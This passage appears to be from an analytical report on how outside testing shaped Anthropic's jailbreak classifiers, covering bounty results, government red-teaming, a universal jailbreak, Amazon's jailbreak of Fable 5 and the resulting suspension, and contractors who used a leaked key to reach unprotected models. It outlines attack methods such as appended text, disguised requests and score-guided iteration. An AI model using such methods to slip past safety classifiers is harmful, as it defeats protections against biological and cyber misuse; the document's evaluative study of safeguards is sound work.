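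Anthropic acknowledged that those results might not hold for Opus 4. The classifiers it planned to release were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests, so they could be easier to beat. Anthropic therefore also replayed successful attacks from earlier bounty testing. The version that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of them, and the version prepared for release blocked 98.3%, so about three quarters fewer got through. However, old attacks are a limited guide to what attackers will try next.

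Past attacks also helped Anthropic show that it could repair its safeguards quickly. It trained a classifier on variations of the first half of a collection of attacks, then tested it on the second half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour, though deploying a new classifier could take days.

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. Its published scores support this only in part. Across the eight questions in the public challenge, successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points for correct detail, compared with 7.0 for an unprotected model. The jailbroken answers kept about 70% of the detail, and on one question they scored higher than the unprotected model's. Most participants also moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so a determined attacker might have got more detail.

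A small trial was more reassuring. Eight novices planned how to acquire a virus using a jailbreak that an expert had developed, and they did no better than eight who had only the internet. Eight people with an unprotected model did significantly better than both groups. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made the model's help much worse, but warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same. It did not say whether this was the jailbreak that won the bounty.

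The bounty contributed to the decision that the safeguards met the ASL-3 standard, and Anthropic patched the main flaw the bounty uncovered. If Anthropic had been unable to fix that flaw, it might have had to restrict Opus 4, but the level would still have been ASL-3.

Anthropic moved the participants on to Opus 4 on launch day, so outsiders could still influence the safeguards after it had set the level. If the company learned of a change that could materially weaken its case for the safeguards, such as jailbreaks becoming much easier to find, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

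### Government attacks on the classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI tested several early versions of the classifiers before the launch of Opus 4 and kept testing newer ones afterwards. They also tested the classifiers for Opus 4.1, although Anthropic arranged no new government tests of that model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what they could use:

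- versions of the models with no protection, partial protection and full protection
- documents on how the safeguards worked and which flaws Anthropic already knew about
- the detailed rules on what the classifiers should block
- the classifiers' scores as the testers worked

An ordinary attacker learns only whether a request got through. The scores also show whether a failed attempt came close, so the institutes could improve their attacks much faster. They could therefore find flaws that outsiders might have found much later or never.

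The institutes reported that some early classifiers could be misled by text added to a request, and Anthropic patched this. The classifiers also missed some disguised harmful requests, so Anthropic improved its detection and filtering. The institutes also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and in September 2025 Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards.

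The most consequential finding was a universal jailbreak that exposed a weakness in the design of the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the discovery "prompted us to fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to deal with the whole class of attack, rather than simply patch the jailbreak. Anthropic has not said as directly that any outside finding about a model's abilities changed the model's level.

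Anthropic does not say which institute found this jailbreak, or when. If the discovery came before Opus 4 launched, the new design was probably part of what Anthropic approved as meeting the ASL-3 standard. If it came later, Anthropic had approved safeguards with a serious weakness that government testers then found. Either is possible because the institutes found flaws both before and after deployment. Anthropic reported no change to a model's level in response to any of these flaws.

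### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Safeguards mattered even more for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Like their 5.1 successors, they are one model in two configurations. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with extra safeguards on biology and hacking, and gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners. It offered the model to the public only because it considered Fable 5's safeguards strong enough.

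Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

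Anthropic did not say that day who had found the jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic named the finder on 30 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon researchers had reported a way to get past the safeguards and have Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. CyberScoop traced the order to the Trump administration's alarm at a report from Amazon.

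Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. As a safety margin, it had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic believed Amazon's technique got some of these requests past the classifiers but did not unlock the dangerous abilities they were meant to block.

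Anthropic had a clear interest in that conclusion, but at least one outside expert agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told *The Atlantic* that the report showed "the model working as intended" for defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). She said Anthropic had given her the report but was not paying her. The government has not given a detailed public explanation, so it is hard to judge whether officials knew of something more serious.

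Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also interrupts more legitimate programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier was probably a modest improvement.

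The US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks related to hacking and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for their severity. It promised the government expanded early access to the safeguards on its most capable new models, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

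No formal risk determination appears to have changed. Under version 3 of the RSP, Anthropic had no level to set and no hacking threshold to apply. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the report published two months after the suspension has no chapter on hacking and no formal rating for it. Anthropic raised two other ratings in that report, but it gave other reasons for both.

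Amazon's finding had a larger immediate effect than any other outside finding about a Claude model, but only because the government acted on it. Anthropic would probably have handled the same report as a routine fix if it had come through a bug bounty. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

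### Do repairs matter less than levels?

Opus 4 already had ASL-3 protections, so proof from an outside tester that it needed them would have changed nothing in practice. The redesign after the institutes' jailbreak probably reduced the risk more than such proof would have, even though raising a model from ASL-2 to ASL-3 is a bigger change than most repairs.

Repairs matter because Anthropic never expected the classifiers to hold all the time. In May 2025, it predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. Jailbreaks that lasted only a day or two would be of limited use to someone who needed weeks of continuous help, but a single gap of 36 days could be enough for much of a project. How quickly outsiders report jailbreaks and Anthropic fixes them can therefore affect the risk as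 much as the total number of days a jailbreak is available.

Some repairs reduce risk only slightly. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon technique, blocking it barely hindered attackers, who could use weaker models instead, and made Fable 5 less useful to programmers. Repairs to the classifiers also help only where the classifiers run, and for eleven months the classifiers did not run on the platforms used by Anthropic's contractors.

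An outside tip in April 2026 revealed another gap on those platforms. According to The Next Web, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which was accessible without biology classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Although the tip did not come from a model evaluation, it led Anthropic to close a route around the classifiers that testing them would not have revealed.

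Anthropic still has reason to rely on outsiders for this work. One goal in its policy, quoted by thezvi, is for its own red-teaming to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. It plans to reach that goal by the time its models can automate AI research.

Repairs are also easier for Anthropic to accept than a higher safety level, because a patch usually lets a release go ahead. Its willingness to fix its classifiers is therefore weak evidence that it would delay or withdraw a model on an outsider's advice. An outside finding did lead to Claude models being withdrawn in June 2026, but Anthropic was obeying a government order that it publicly opposed.
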